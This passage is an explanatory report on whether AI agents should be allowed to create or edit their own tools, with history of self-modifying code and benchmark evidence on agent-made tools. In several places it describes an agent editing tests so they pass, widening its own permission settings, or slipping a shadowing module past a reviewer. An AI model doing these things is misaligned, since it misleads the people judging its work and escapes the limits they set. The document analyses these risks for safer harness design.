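# Should AI agents be permitted to modify their own tools during a task?

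## What counts as an agent modifying its own tools

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It picks an action, receives the result and picks the next one until the task is done. The model itself only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness (or scaffold in some papers), turns parts of that text into actions. A tool is anything the agent can invoke to act or get information, such as a shell command, a script or a remote service. Anthropic makes the same distinction between model and harness for its coding product, where Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness that gives it files, a shell, a permission check and the loop.

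Many of an agent's tools are ordinary files, as are the settings that govern them. Agents that write software routinely create and edit files, so they can also build a new tool during a task or change one that people gave them. "Modifying its own tools" therefore covers both writing a throwaway script in a temporary folder and rewriting the list of the agent's own permissions, which should not fall under the same rule.

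### How a request becomes an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when a response contains no tool call.

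The harness checks permissions after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes three kinds of rule in Claude Code's settings files: deny rules block a call, ask rules pause it for a person, and allow rules let it through. The harness tries them in that order and applies the first match. An operator can also attach hooks, small scripts that inspect a call before the rules apply. Anthropic notes that a hook can block a call but cannot override a deny rule. Because the harness enforces the rules and hooks, a prompt that forbids an action affects what the model attempts but not what the harness will run.

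When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output. It then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. A different approach may still reach a blocked file, because blocking one route may leave others open. Beneath the rules there may also be a sandbox, in which the operating system limits which files and networks a process can reach. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish the two layers, with the sandbox determining what the agent can touch and the rules determining when it must ask.

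Anthropic illustrates the loop with a user who asks Claude to fix the failing tests for `auth.ts`. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. The editing tool takes a file name, so Claude could have edited the test file instead and made all three tests pass just as easily, and the loop would have looked the same.

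### A shell and write access are enough

An agent can make its own tools with a shell and permission to write files, so the harness needs no special feature for this. Bolin shows that the default shell tool in Codex takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The command can be any program the sandbox permits, so an agent that can write files can save a script and then run it by name as a new tool. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that works this way, starting with only a shell. Editing an existing tool is even easier because the file is already there.

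Changes can take effect without anyone restarting the harness, so there is no natural pause at which a person would review them. Claude Code watches its folders of skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that the model loads when they are relevant. Anthropic says that an added, edited or deleted skill takes effect within the running session, and that when a user changes a permission rule while Claude is working, the new rule applies from the next tool call.

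A permission rule for a shell command matches the command's text, so it does not detect changes to the script that the command runs. Suppose a user has allowed `python import_dates.py`. If the agent then edits `import_dates.py`, the same command still matches the rule but runs a different program. Long-lasting approvals make this worse. In the scheme Anthropic describes, "don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits but permanently for a shell command in a given project, so an approval can still apply after the code the user had in mind has changed. Rules against editing a particular file also have a gap. They cover the harness's own editing tools and familiar shell commands such as `sed`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself, so the sandbox is needed to prevent that kind of edit.

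An agent normally cannot rewrite the code of a remote service, because that code runs on someone else's computer, though it may be able to edit the local file that lists which services to connect to. Bolin mentions that the operator of a service can also change the tools it offers in the middle of a conversation. This is a real risk, but the operator is then the one modifying the agent's tools, and locking the agent's own files does not prevent it.

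### Four kinds of file

Suppose a company uses a shared script to import orders from its suppliers' files every night. The script reads `03/04/2026` as 4 March because the American office's suppliers write the month first. A new supplier in Leeds writes the day first. The job stops when the script reaches `25/04/2026` in that supplier's file, because there is no month 25. A test built from the supplier's sample also fails, because the script reads `03/04/2026` as 4 March instead of 3 April. Somebody asks an agent to repair the job, and the agent has a shell and write access.

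An agent could write a small parser in a temporary folder to list every date in a new file and the possible readings of each. This parser is an **agent-made tool**. It changes what the agent can find out about the problem, and nobody else needs to know it existed as long as it only reads files.

The agent could edit the shared import script, which is a **supplied tool** because people provided it before the task began and others run it. Switching the script to day-first dates repairs the job and makes the test pass, but it breaks the American office's imports. A date such as `03/25/2026` now stops their job, which someone will notice, but `03/04/2026` enters the database as 3 April instead of 4 March without an error. A more careful edit, choosing the date order by supplier, would harm no one. Either edit changes the script for everyone who runs it, and most of them have no part in the task.

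The agent could also edit the test to expect 4 March, so that the test passes while the import remains wrong. Tests, graders, timers and logs are **checkers**, which people rely on to judge what the agent did. Editing this one misleads whoever decides whether to accept the repair, and anyone who later trusts the test. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah, 2026) lists context, control, verification and the interfaces for action as the four parts of a harness open to rewriting, and describes tampering with the evaluator as a recurring failure. Editing a test can be legitimate, since the supplier's sample might be wrong or the expected date might be a typing error. But an agent is badly placed to decide whether the test of its own repair is wrong.

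The last candidate is the file of **permission settings**, which lists what the agent may do without asking. The agent might add a rule that lets it run database commands freely. This doesn't change any dates, but it widens what the harness will run without a person's approval, in this task and in any later one under the same settings. Teams can keep these settings in version control and distribute them to every developer, so one added line may affect colleagues who don't know about the date job. A harness can treat the file as a protected path, which means the agent needs special approval to write to it, even if it is in the agent's working folder.

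A file can be both the object of a task and a tool. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, distinguish changes to the program an agent is working on from changes to the agent itself. By their criterion, repairing a program is task work. The import script is the program the user wants repaired, but it is also a tool that other people's nightly jobs call. The American office's dates still come out wrong if the edit is classed as task work, so a decision about permission should be based on the script's wider role as a shared tool.

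A file can also move from one kind to another, as when a by-product of one agent's task becomes a shared checker. Claude Code comes with a skill called `/verify`, which builds and runs an application to confirm that a change works. When nobody has recorded how to launch the application, Claude writes the steps that worked into a file in the repository, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Later runs and other agents follow that file. If it sits at the top level of the repository, it replaces the built-in `/verify`, and Claude Code's default instructions for later sessions tell Claude to run it before most commits.

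### Creating, editing and how long a change lasts

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) treats making tools and refining them as separate abilities, partly because a new tool is often brittle and needs repeated correction before it is reliable. Its definition of refinement includes rewriting a tool's documentation, since the model relies on that text to use the tool correctly.

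For permission, creating a tool differs from editing one mainly because others may already depend on the existing file. A new parser has no users yet, but the import script has many, and an edit would change its behaviour under the same name without their having asked for it. Creating a file can have the same effect if the harness looks tools up by name. In Claude Code, for example, a skill defined by a user or project replaces a bundled skill with the same name, according to Anthropic's documentation. A policy that allows new files but forbids edits can therefore still let an agent replace an existing tool.

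A change is task-scoped if it disappears when the task ends, and persistent if it remains for later tasks, users or agents. The time at which an agent writes a change is a poor guide to which kind it is. Zhou and colleagues sort changes by when they come into use (within a task, after it, or after evidence from many tasks), and Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish adapting during a task from adapting between tasks. Both schemes class a script written mid-task as within-task, but the script is persistent if the agent commits it to the repository.

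Where a file is saved is a better guide. Under Anthropic's rules for skills, the same text can reach different people depending on its location. A skill in the user's home folder loads in all of that user's projects on the machine. A skill committed to a repository reaches everyone who works in it, and one in an organisation's managed settings reaches every user on the machines where the organisation deploys it.

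A task-scoped tool can also have effects after the task ends. If nobody resets the machine, a temporary folder keeps its contents, and the next agent may find and use them. Even deleting a tool does not undo what it did. If the scratch parser had also written its corrected dates into the live database, those rows would remain after the parser was deleted.

None of these changes retrains the model. In the notation of *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the set of tools changes from one step to the next while the model's parameters stay fixed (θₜ₊₁ = θₜ).

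### The question to settle

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, ask which of an agent's self-generated changes should persist, and they put the decision in a gate outside the agent. Their agent proposes changes to its operating instructions, but the same question applies to tools. It is slightly too narrow, though, because a change discarded at the end of a task may already have done harm. An edited test does its harm when someone reads the result and accepts the repair, and an edited permission file can do harm as soon as the harness applies the new rule.

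So each write needs its own decision about whether the harness should allow it, under what checks, and for how long. In the date-import case, someone must decide whether the agent may write its parser without asking, and what deletes the parser afterwards. For the import script, they must decide who besides the requester has to approve an edit, and how the American office gets the old version back if the edit turns out badly. For the test, the question is whether the agent may change it at all or only propose a change to a person. It is not obvious that an agent should ever be able to write to the permission settings.

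## What the history of self-modifying programs teaches

A program that alters its own instructions while it runs is called **self-modifying code**. Programmers have been deciding whether to allow it since the first computers. In the 1940s they had to, because the machines could do little useful work otherwise. By the early 2000s, some operating systems blocked it by default. An agent that edits its scripts fits the definition only loosely, because it changes only its tools. Some of the reasons for restricting self-modifying code apply directly to agents, but others hardly apply.

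### Why early programs rewrote themselves

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory as numbers, alongside its data. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (1946), saw that programs for such a machine would have to change their own instructions. Their example was interpolation, where a program looks up the table entries nearest to a value it has computed. Each instruction names one fixed memory location, but the location needed depends on the computed value, so the program has to write that location into the instruction. They called this a partial substitution because it replaces only the address within the instruction.

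Adding up a list raises the same problem. In the sketch below, the number to the left of each line is that line's memory address, and the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is stored at addresses 20 to 24.

```
 9   total = 0
10   total = total + contents of location 20
11   add 1 to the location number inside line 10
12   if that number is below 25, go back to line 10
13   stop
```

On the first pass, line 10 adds the contents of location 20 to the total. Line 11 then changes line 10 to refer to location 21, and so on. After five passes the total is 15, line 10 refers to location 25, and the program stops. The programmer could instead have written a separate add instruction for every number, but those instructions would fill as much memory as the list. EDSAC, the Cambridge computer that began running in 1949, had room for 1,024 short numbers, instructions and data combined.

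*Programming the EDSAC* (Herbert, 2022) gives a working version for that machine. The program loads its own add instruction as if it were a number, adds 2 and writes it back. Adding 2 raises the address by one, because the last binary digit of an instruction marks the length of the number to be fetched and the address begins one digit further up. EDSAC programs also rewrote themselves whenever they used a subroutine, a piece of code that many parts of a program can call. The subroutine built a jump back to its caller and wrote that jump over its own last instruction.

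The index register removed the need to rewrite the loop. It is a small separate store whose contents the machine adds to an address just before using it:

```
 8   total = 0
 9   i = 0
10   total = total + contents of location (20 + i)
11   i = i + 1
12   if i is below 5, go back to line 10
13   stop
```

Line 10 now stays the same throughout. Kilburn (1949) described the first such device, a storage tube labelled B, in *The University of Manchester Universal High-Speed Digital Computing Machine*. He wrote that the older method was often inconvenient and wasteful of time and storage. Williams and Kilburn (1951) wrote that the B tube allowed instructions to be "modified in their effect without being modified in their stored form". Their next machine had eight of these registers and could also count with them, which saved four instructions in every counting loop. EDSAC later used the idea too.

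### Why the practice retreated

Index registers made self-modification unnecessary for ordinary loops, and other developments, including program sharing, gave programmers reasons to avoid it. When several people use a computer at once, keeping a single copy of a common program for all of them saves memory. Suppose Ann and Ben both run the first summing loop from one copy, each with a private total. If the machine switches from Ann to Ben when line 10 refers to location 22, Ben's run starts there, misses the first two numbers and gives 12 instead of 15, with no error message. The second version avoids this because the operating system can save and restore a separate `i` for each user. Shared programs therefore had to stay fixed, and systems came to load them into memory that programs could not write to.

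Self-modifying programs are also hard to debug, because the listing stops matching the program after the first pass. When the first loop finishes, line 10 refers to location 25. If someone reruns the program without restoring that line, it adds whatever is in location 25 and stops. Ed Nather described a worse case in a well-known piece of programming folklore he posted to Usenet in 1983. He had to fix a blackjack program written by a colleague who had left, and he found a loop with no visible exit. The loop kept adding 1 to the address in one of its own instructions. At the highest possible address, the addition carried over into the part that named the operation and turned the instruction into a jump out of the loop. Nather told the story from memory and got some details wrong, but nobody could have found that exit by reading the listing as written.

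Anyone who wants to establish in advance what a program will do faces the same difficulty. A reader can see which locations the second loop touches, but for the first, the reader has to work through every change the program makes to itself. If those changes depend on input, there may be too many possibilities to check. The speed advantage also shrank, because modern processors fetch instructions ahead of time and keep copies in fast memory, and a program that rewrites itself forces them to discard those copies.

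### Write-xor-execute and signed code

Attackers gave operating system designers a stronger reason to intervene. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a space that is too small for it, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker can put machine instructions in that input. If the memory is both writable and executable, the attacker may be able to make the processor run them.

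The **write-xor-execute** rule (W^X) says that a region of memory may be writable or executable, but not both at once. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, adopted it in version 3.3, on 1 May 2003. Miller (2003), in *OpenBSD 3.3 released*, explained that an attacker would have nowhere to write code that the machine could run. The rule at first covered four processor families whose hardware could mark memory as non-executable. OpenBSD planned to extend it to ordinary PCs in version 3.4.

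PaX, a set of security patches for Linux, went further. Its 2003 design notes apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program that doesn't need to generate code while running should not be able to. PaX also prevents a program from writing to a region of memory and then making it executable. It deliberately still lets programs load new code from files, so an attacker who can create files on the machine can introduce code that way. The designers left that route to other access controls.

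Write-xor-execute prevents memory from being writable and executable at the same time, but it still allows code to be written first and run afterward, which is how agents make their tools. The rule restricts scripts even less. When an agent runs `python import_dates.py`, the executable code in memory belongs mostly to the Python interpreter, which hasn't changed, and the interpreter reads the script as data. A machine can therefore enforce write-xor-execute strictly and still run whatever the agent has just written into the script.

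Code signing lets an operating system check that a program file came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher computes a content hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents, and signs it with that key. Microsoft introduced its Authenticode scheme for downloaded programs in 1996, and Apple has required signatures on iPhone apps since it opened the App Store in 2008. A signed program that rewrites its own file no longer matches its signature. But a signature doesn't show that a program is any good, since a publisher can sign a faulty one, and the same limit applies to signed releases of agents' tools.

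### The exceptions that survived

Some programs have to generate code to work well. A just-in-time compiler, found in Java systems and web browsers, translates a program into machine instructions as it runs, which makes it much faster. PaX, a security patch for Linux, blocked this kind of code generation and so stopped Java from working. Its author said in November 2003, in a message quoted in the Debian mailing-list thread *Exec-Shield vs. PaX*, that this was deliberate, to draw attention to run-time code generation as "an important privilege that should be carefully managed". PaX let administrators exempt individual programs, but its designers warned that they could not guarantee anything about attacks on an exempted program.

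They also sketched a way for such programs to comply. A program would request a region of memory that was writable and could later become executable, write its code there, and then make a separate request to switch the region to executable and read-only. The region would never be both writable and executable, and the system could apply a rule at the moment of the switch. Apple used a narrow exemption on the iPhone. In 2011 it gave its own browser, Safari, a just-in-time compiler for JavaScript, while other companies' apps that displayed web pages had to run without one.

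People can tolerate just-in-time compilation because its output is constrained. The compiler is a fixed program that its developers can test at length. Its output should do what the original program would have done, only faster, so developers can check a translation against the original. The generated code also usually disappears when the program exits.

Live kernel patching, which repairs the core of an operating system while it runs, satisfies different conditions. It avoids restarting a busy server, which would interrupt service. Since 2015, Linux has been able to redirect calls from a faulty kernel function to a replacement without a restart. Later versions move each running task to the new function only when the task is not in the middle of the old one. Patching this way changes a shared program while people are using it, which the retreat from self-modification was meant to stop. But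 people write and test the patch beforehand, only an administrator can install it, and the old function stays in memory, so the administrator can usually switch back.

Operating-system researchers have also worked on a harder case, in which the system accepts new code from someone it doesn't trust. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents that extend themselves, recalls four of their answers:

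- SPIN accepted extensions only in a programming language whose rules prevented them from interfering with memory that wasn't theirs.
- VINO ran each extension as a transaction, so that the system could undo its changes if it failed.
- Proof-carrying code required the supplier to attach a mathematical proof that the code obeyed a stated rule. A small checker verified the proof, so nobody had to trust the supplier.
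- Singularity sealed each process when it started and let no further code in.

These systems limited what untrusted code could do, made its effects reversible, or required evidence before running it, and none relied on predicting what the code would be.

### Thompson's altered compiler

Having someone read an agent's edits is a natural safeguard, but *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that reading a program's source code is not always enough. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, first presented the argument in a lecture in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023).

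A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which the machine runs. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so programmers used the old compiler to build each new one. Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to treat `\v` as the vertical tab, character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so the programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler recognises `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v` and compile again. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler built this way gets it from the executable that compiled it.

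The attack works the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson made a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was compiling a compiler and inserted both alterations into the result. After building this version once, he could remove both alterations from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the altered executable got another altered compiler, which still added Thompson's password to the login program.

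Thompson concluded that reading a program's source code, however carefully, cannot show that the program is safe if the tools that built it are untrustworthy. He said the same of other programs that handle programs, down to a processor's microcode. The idea came from an Air Force review of an earlier operating system, Multics. Garcia (2023), in *trusting trust code*, had always wondered whether it was only a thought experiment. Thompson had in fact written the code, and Russ Cox published it with annotations in 2023.

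David A. Wheeler published a partial answer in 2005. His 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains the method and proves a more general version. Suppose that a suspect compiler executable, A, was built from its own source. The tester compiles that source with a second, independent compiler to get B. A and B contain different machine instructions because different compilers made them, but they should behave alike because they come from the same source. The tester then compiles the source again with B. If A does only what its source specifies, the result matches A bit for bit. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one deliberately made malicious.

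A match shows only that the source accurately describes the executable. Someone still has to read the source to find out whether the compiler does anything harmful, but after a match, what they find also applies to the executable. The test also requires a deterministic compiler, one that always produces the same output from the same input.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Agents mostly edit readable source, which removes much of the old debugging problem. A reviewer can compare the import script before and after an edit, which nobody could easily do with an EDSAC program halfway through a loop. A weaker form of the problem remains when an agent edits a script three times and runs it after each edit. A reviewer can't explain the first two results from the final version alone, and needs to know which version produced each result.

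The lesson about shared programs applies almost unchanged to shared tools. Switching the import script to day-first dates harms the American office much as Ann's half-finished loop harmed Ben. The repair can be similar to the index register. Each supplier's import can pass the date order to the script as a value, so the script handles different orders without being edited. Many edits to supplied tools could be replaced by settings in this way, but someone must add each setting first, and it covers only the variation they foresaw.

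Programmers lost little when they gave up self-modifying loops, because an index register gave the same result with less trouble. But an agent usually writes a tool because no existing tool does the job, so a ban may mean that the job doesn't get done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that connects self-modifying code with self-modifying agents, identifies the advantage of such agents as open-endedness, the ability to keep improving beyond the limits of a fixed, human-written procedure. The history therefore gives weak support for banning agent-made tools outright, but much better support for keeping them away from code that others share.

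A model's edits are also harder to predict. Every change that the summing loop makes to itself follows from its listing, and a just-in-time compiler is a fixed program whose output is either correct or incorrect. A model's next edit depends on the request, the files and web pages it has read, and often chance. Testing the model on past edits gives some idea of how often it goes wrong, but it can't justify the trust in the next edit that testing a compiler justifies in its translations. Wheeler's bit-for-bit comparison doesn't work here either, because two honest agents given the same request will write different scripts, and there is no single correct text to compare them with.

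The closer precedents are live patching and the research on untrusted extensions, which set conditions on the change and its effects. *L3M* observes that agents that write code have so far had no comparable limit, because nothing specifies what authority the new code holds. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes an agent that may rewrite its own code and prompts under conditions similar to those for live patches. Several models review each change, and the operator can always roll the agent back or stop it. Rollback is less complete for agents than for VINO, because restoring an agent's old code does not recall an email the new code has sent. The review by models also involves no human tester, whereas a kernel patch normally has one.

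Thompson's argument applies wherever a reviewer reads one file and trusts the rest. Suppose the import script, `import_dates.py`, reads suppliers' files with Python's standard `csv` module, and an agent saves a file named `csv.py` beside the script without changing the script itself. Python searches the script's folder first, so it loads the agent's file instead of the standard module. A reviewer who reads only the script finds nothing wrong. The extra file is visible, which makes this easier to catch than Thompson's compiler, but approving the script alone would still give little assurance. Approval would also give little assurance if the agent could edit the program that builds the software or the one that displays changes for review.

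Agents that build their own successors come closest to Thompson's case. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studies attacks on three research agents of this kind and warns that the first trusted link in the chain will often no longer be a human. A tool that later agents use to write or test other tools can pass on a fault long after anyone last read its source, but a parser that an agent writes, uses once and deletes does not create this risk, provided its output is checked.

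## What agents gain from making and editing tools

Forbidding an agent to write tools is a loss only if the tools would have helped. Researchers have been trying to measure the benefit since 2023, and their results depend heavily on what the agent could already do. An agent that starts with no tools has to build some before it can do much. One that already has a shell gains far less from building more, and some models do worse when told to try.

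### Early tool-making research

In 2023, several groups began asking language models to write tools as well as use them. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, by Cai and colleagues, split the work between two models. GPT-4 used a few examples of a type of problem to write a Python function that solved it, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 applied the function to new problems of that type. The pair did about as well as GPT-4 doing both jobs, and cost less to run. CREATOR, by Qian and colleagues, had a model write a general tool first and then work out how to apply it to the specific problem. Voyager, by Wang and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft and saved the programs that worked so it could combine them into longer ones.

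*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) distinguishes these systems by whether they keep the tools they make. CREATOR made tools for one problem and did not keep them, whereas Voyager built up a library. Live-SWE-agent, which provides the best-known evidence on tool-making during real software work, also does not keep its tools from one problem to the next.

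### How Live-SWE-agent makes tools

In November 2025, Xia and colleagues built Live-SWE-agent on top of mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model one tool, a bash shell. They made only two changes, both to the text the model receives.

The opening prompt explains, with an example, how to write a Python script and run it as a tool. It tells the model to create at least a simple tool for editing files, and adds that a tool can serve any purpose and need not be general. The other change is a short message that the harness sends with the output of each command. It asks the model to reflect on its steps so far and decide whether a new tool would help, and adds that having basic bash commands is no reason to avoid making tools. If the output exceeds 10,000 characters, the model instead gets a warning that suggests, among other things, making a tool that shows fewer lines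 at a time.

A tool in this system is any script that the agent can run, and most do ordinary work. The editing tool replaces, inserts or deletes lines in a file and reports whether it found the text it was supposed to replace. If the text isn't there, the standard command `sed` changes nothing but still signals success, so an agent may wrongly believe that it has fixed the bug. A search tool looks for a piece of code, skips folders that rarely matter, prints the surrounding lines and stops after 20 matches. An agent could do the same with a long chain of bash commands, but it would have to get every option right each time.

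Other tools suit a single problem. One issue came from Open Library, a book catalogue that handles records in MARC, a library format. Some MARC files are binary and unreadable when printed in a shell, so the agent wrote a script that decodes a record and prints its language fields. It used the script to inspect the files used as test cases. For an issue in another project, written in the language Go, the agent made a small analyser that finds definitions, references and imports. It then solved the issue, which the best earlier system had failed to do.

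Xia and colleagues considered but rejected supplying every tool at the start. The need for a MARC reader isn't immediately obvious from the Open Library issue, and a large collection of tools can mislead a model. The agent also revises its tools as it learns more about the bug.

The prompt tells the agent to change ordinary source files but not tests or configuration files, although the shell would not block such edits. The submission command at the end of the prompt collects every new or changed file in the repository, so a tool saved there would become part of the submitted repair. The MARC reader and the Go analyser were not included because the agent had saved them in a temporary folder.

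### Scores with and without the tool-making prompt

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from Python projects, each with a description that human developers have checked. Xia and colleagues gave Live-SWE-agent one attempt at each problem and compared the results with published scores for plain mini-SWE-agent using the same models.

| Model | Plain mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Average cost per issue |
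|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

All four models improved, by 3.2 to 4.8 points. Each gain is based on a single attempt per problem, so chance could explain part of any one of them, but it is less likely to explain why all four models improved.

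The extra cost was modest but varied by model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet cost an additional $0.12 per issue, or $60 over 500 issues, and solved 24 more of them, so each extra solved issue cost $2.50. That is roughly three times the average of about $0.79 per solved issue under the plain harness. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 extra issues cost about $0.63 each. GPT-5 solved 17 more and cost slightly less overall, because a custom tool sometimes replaced a series of complicated commands. These figures include model charges but not the time people spend reviewing the results.

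Plain mini-SWE-agent offers no specialised tools, so the table doesn't show how agent-made tools compare with good ones written by people. Results on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, allow a rough comparison. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 45.8% of its 731 public problems. SWE-agent, a larger harness with handmade tools for viewing and editing files, had solved 43.6% with the same model. The difference is about 16 problems, and again one of the two scores is a published one. These results suggest that a few scripts written during the task can match a general-purpose toolset for which people wrote close to 7,000 lines of code, including the harness.

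These scores are now out of date. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all running in mini-SWE-agent without Live-SWE-agent's additions. At 97%, only 15 problems remain unsolved, fewer than the number of extra problems each 2025 model solved with the tool-making prompt. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it flawed. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on this benchmark with 2026 models, and a repeat would have little room to show a gain.

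### Encouragement and permission

Xia and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of their system to find out what each contributes. They used Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 problems drawn at random from the 500. The agent solved 62% without any mention of tool-making, 64% with the tool-making instructions in the opening prompt but no reflection message, and 76% with both.

The version without reflection still made 2.9 tools per problem on average, against 3.3 for the full system, but it solved only one more problem than the version that made none. Xia and colleagues think the reflection message helps because it reminds the agent to design tools for the particular issue. That may be right, but the message also makes the model review its progress after every step, which could help even if the model never wrote a tool. The ablation didn't include a version that reflects without being prompted to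 make tools, which would be needed to test this.

Fifty problems is also a very small sample. The 14-point gain amounts to seven problems, and the same model gained only 4.8 points on all 500. The uncertainty is clearer with GPT-5-Mini, whose score with the tool-making prompt fell from 60% to 58% on the 50 problems but rose on the full set.

GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model tested, fell from solving 44% of problems (22) to 14% (7) when instructed to make tools. That drop is too large to be explained by the choice of problems. Xia and colleagues read its attempts and found that it did not understand what the custom tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Stronger models improved, with GPT-5 rising from 60% to 68% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 58% to 64%. An instruction to make tools can therefore hurt the performance of a less capable model, and an operator who switches to a cheaper model would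 need to test the instruction again.

A larger problem for anyone setting permissions is that both agents in the comparison had the same ones. Plain mini-SWE-agent also has bash, so it could write and run scripts at any time, and its standard prompt recommends creating one to reproduce the bug. Live-SWE-agent added encouragement to make tools, and the 3.2 to 4.8 points measure the effect of that encouragement. An agent that could not save scripts might lose much more than that, or almost nothing if it could type the same code directly into the shell.

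The study provides even less evidence about editing supplied tools, because the agent started with only the standard commands and revised only its own tools, which nobody else was using.

### What 2026 models do with a shell

Newer models write scripts readily. *CUAWright* (2026) describes an interface that gives agents operating a computer a local workspace where they can save files. On OSWorld 2, a benchmark of computer tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one script or similar file in 84.8% of tasks. In one task, the agent had to find medical records among the files on a desktop. It wrote a tool that combined all the image files into a single picture, so it could look through them at once instead of opening each one.

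The agent made 776 such files, and only 24.7% of them appeared in two or more separate commands. A rule requiring a person to approve every new script would constantly interrupt this kind of work, mostly over files that the agent runs once.

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran the most informative comparison with recent models. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two collections of office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm, complete with chat, file storage and simulated coworkers, and supplied 174 tasks. APEX-Agents supplied 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each model attempted every task under five arrangements, including these three:

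- a fixed catalogue of tools, each with a set name and set inputs, and no shell
- a shell alone
- a shell with a folder that persisted from task to task, and a prompt encouraging the agent to save reusable tools there

Saving tools brought no detectable gain over the shell alone. Across both models, the average score changed by −1.6 points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.3) and by −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +2.0). The agents did use the tools they made. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 wrote ten tools and called all of them in later tasks, and the two models together used a text extractor in 254 task attempts. Saving tools didn't consistently reduce costs either. The average cost per task fell by two cents in one of the four combinations of model and benchmark and rose by two to five cents in the other three.

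The likely reason is that the agent with only a shell was already writing programs. On APEX-Agents, its typical shell call contained 12 lines of code, compared with 5 when it could save tools. Saving tools shortened the calls, but the model could write the same code again whenever it needed to.

Comparing the shell with the fixed catalogue comes closer to testing permission, because an agent without a shell can't run a program of its own. The difference was large, with the shell alone scoring 24.6 points higher than the catalogue on TheAgentCompany and 6.2 higher on APEX-Agents. Letting the model write programs that could only call catalogue tools was not enough to match the shell, as this arrangement scored 21.2 and 7.7 points lower on the two benchmarks.

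Some of this gap has causes other than the value of making tools. A shell also gives access to software and services that the catalogue leaves out. The researchers also wrote TheAgentCompany's catalogue of 60 tools themselves, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. The benefit was greatest in software engineering, while in corporate law all the arrangements scored about the same.

### Starting with no tools at all

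*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that starts with no tools and keeps the ones it makes. For each question, one component looks for suitable saved tools, another writes any that are missing as Python functions, and a third uses the tools to answer the question. The third can also pause partway through to request another tool it needs. The system handles questions in batches, and after each batch a language model merges each group of tools that do similar things into a single tool.

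Yunjue Agent, which runs on Gemini 3 Pro, outscored that model on several benchmarks. On DeepSearchQA, which requires long web searches, it scored 73.5 against the model's 56.6. On FinSearchComp, a set of questions about financial data, it scored 65.0 against 49.9. Its lead was only 2.2 points (48.0 against 45.8) on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects.

The baseline, Gemini 3 Pro, had web search and a Python interpreter in these comparisons, so having tools doesn't by itself explain the gains. But most of the baseline scores are published figures, and Yunjue Agent also divides its work among several components that the baseline lacks. The comparisons therefore can't show how much of the difference came from Yunjue Agent's tools.

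The agent made only 97 tools while working through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It most often used a web search, a function that fetches the text of a page, and a calculator. Most developers would supply these from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a model can build a sensible basic toolset unaided, though people could have provided much of it in an afternoon.

The researchers also gave the system the 97 tools before it started the other four benchmarks. Its scores were between 0.4 and 3.7 points higher than when it started without them. The main benefit was that the system did not have to write the tools again. It wrote 8 new tools instead of 18 on FinSearchComp, and none instead of 13 and 16 on two others.

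*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* argues that creating tools is most valuable when it makes the solution to one problem reusable. Yunjue Agent's results fit that view to a small degree, but Mak and colleagues' results don't, at least for agents that have a shell. Zhou and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a tool can work as intended without making the agent better at later tasks.

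### Self-written tools against human-written ones

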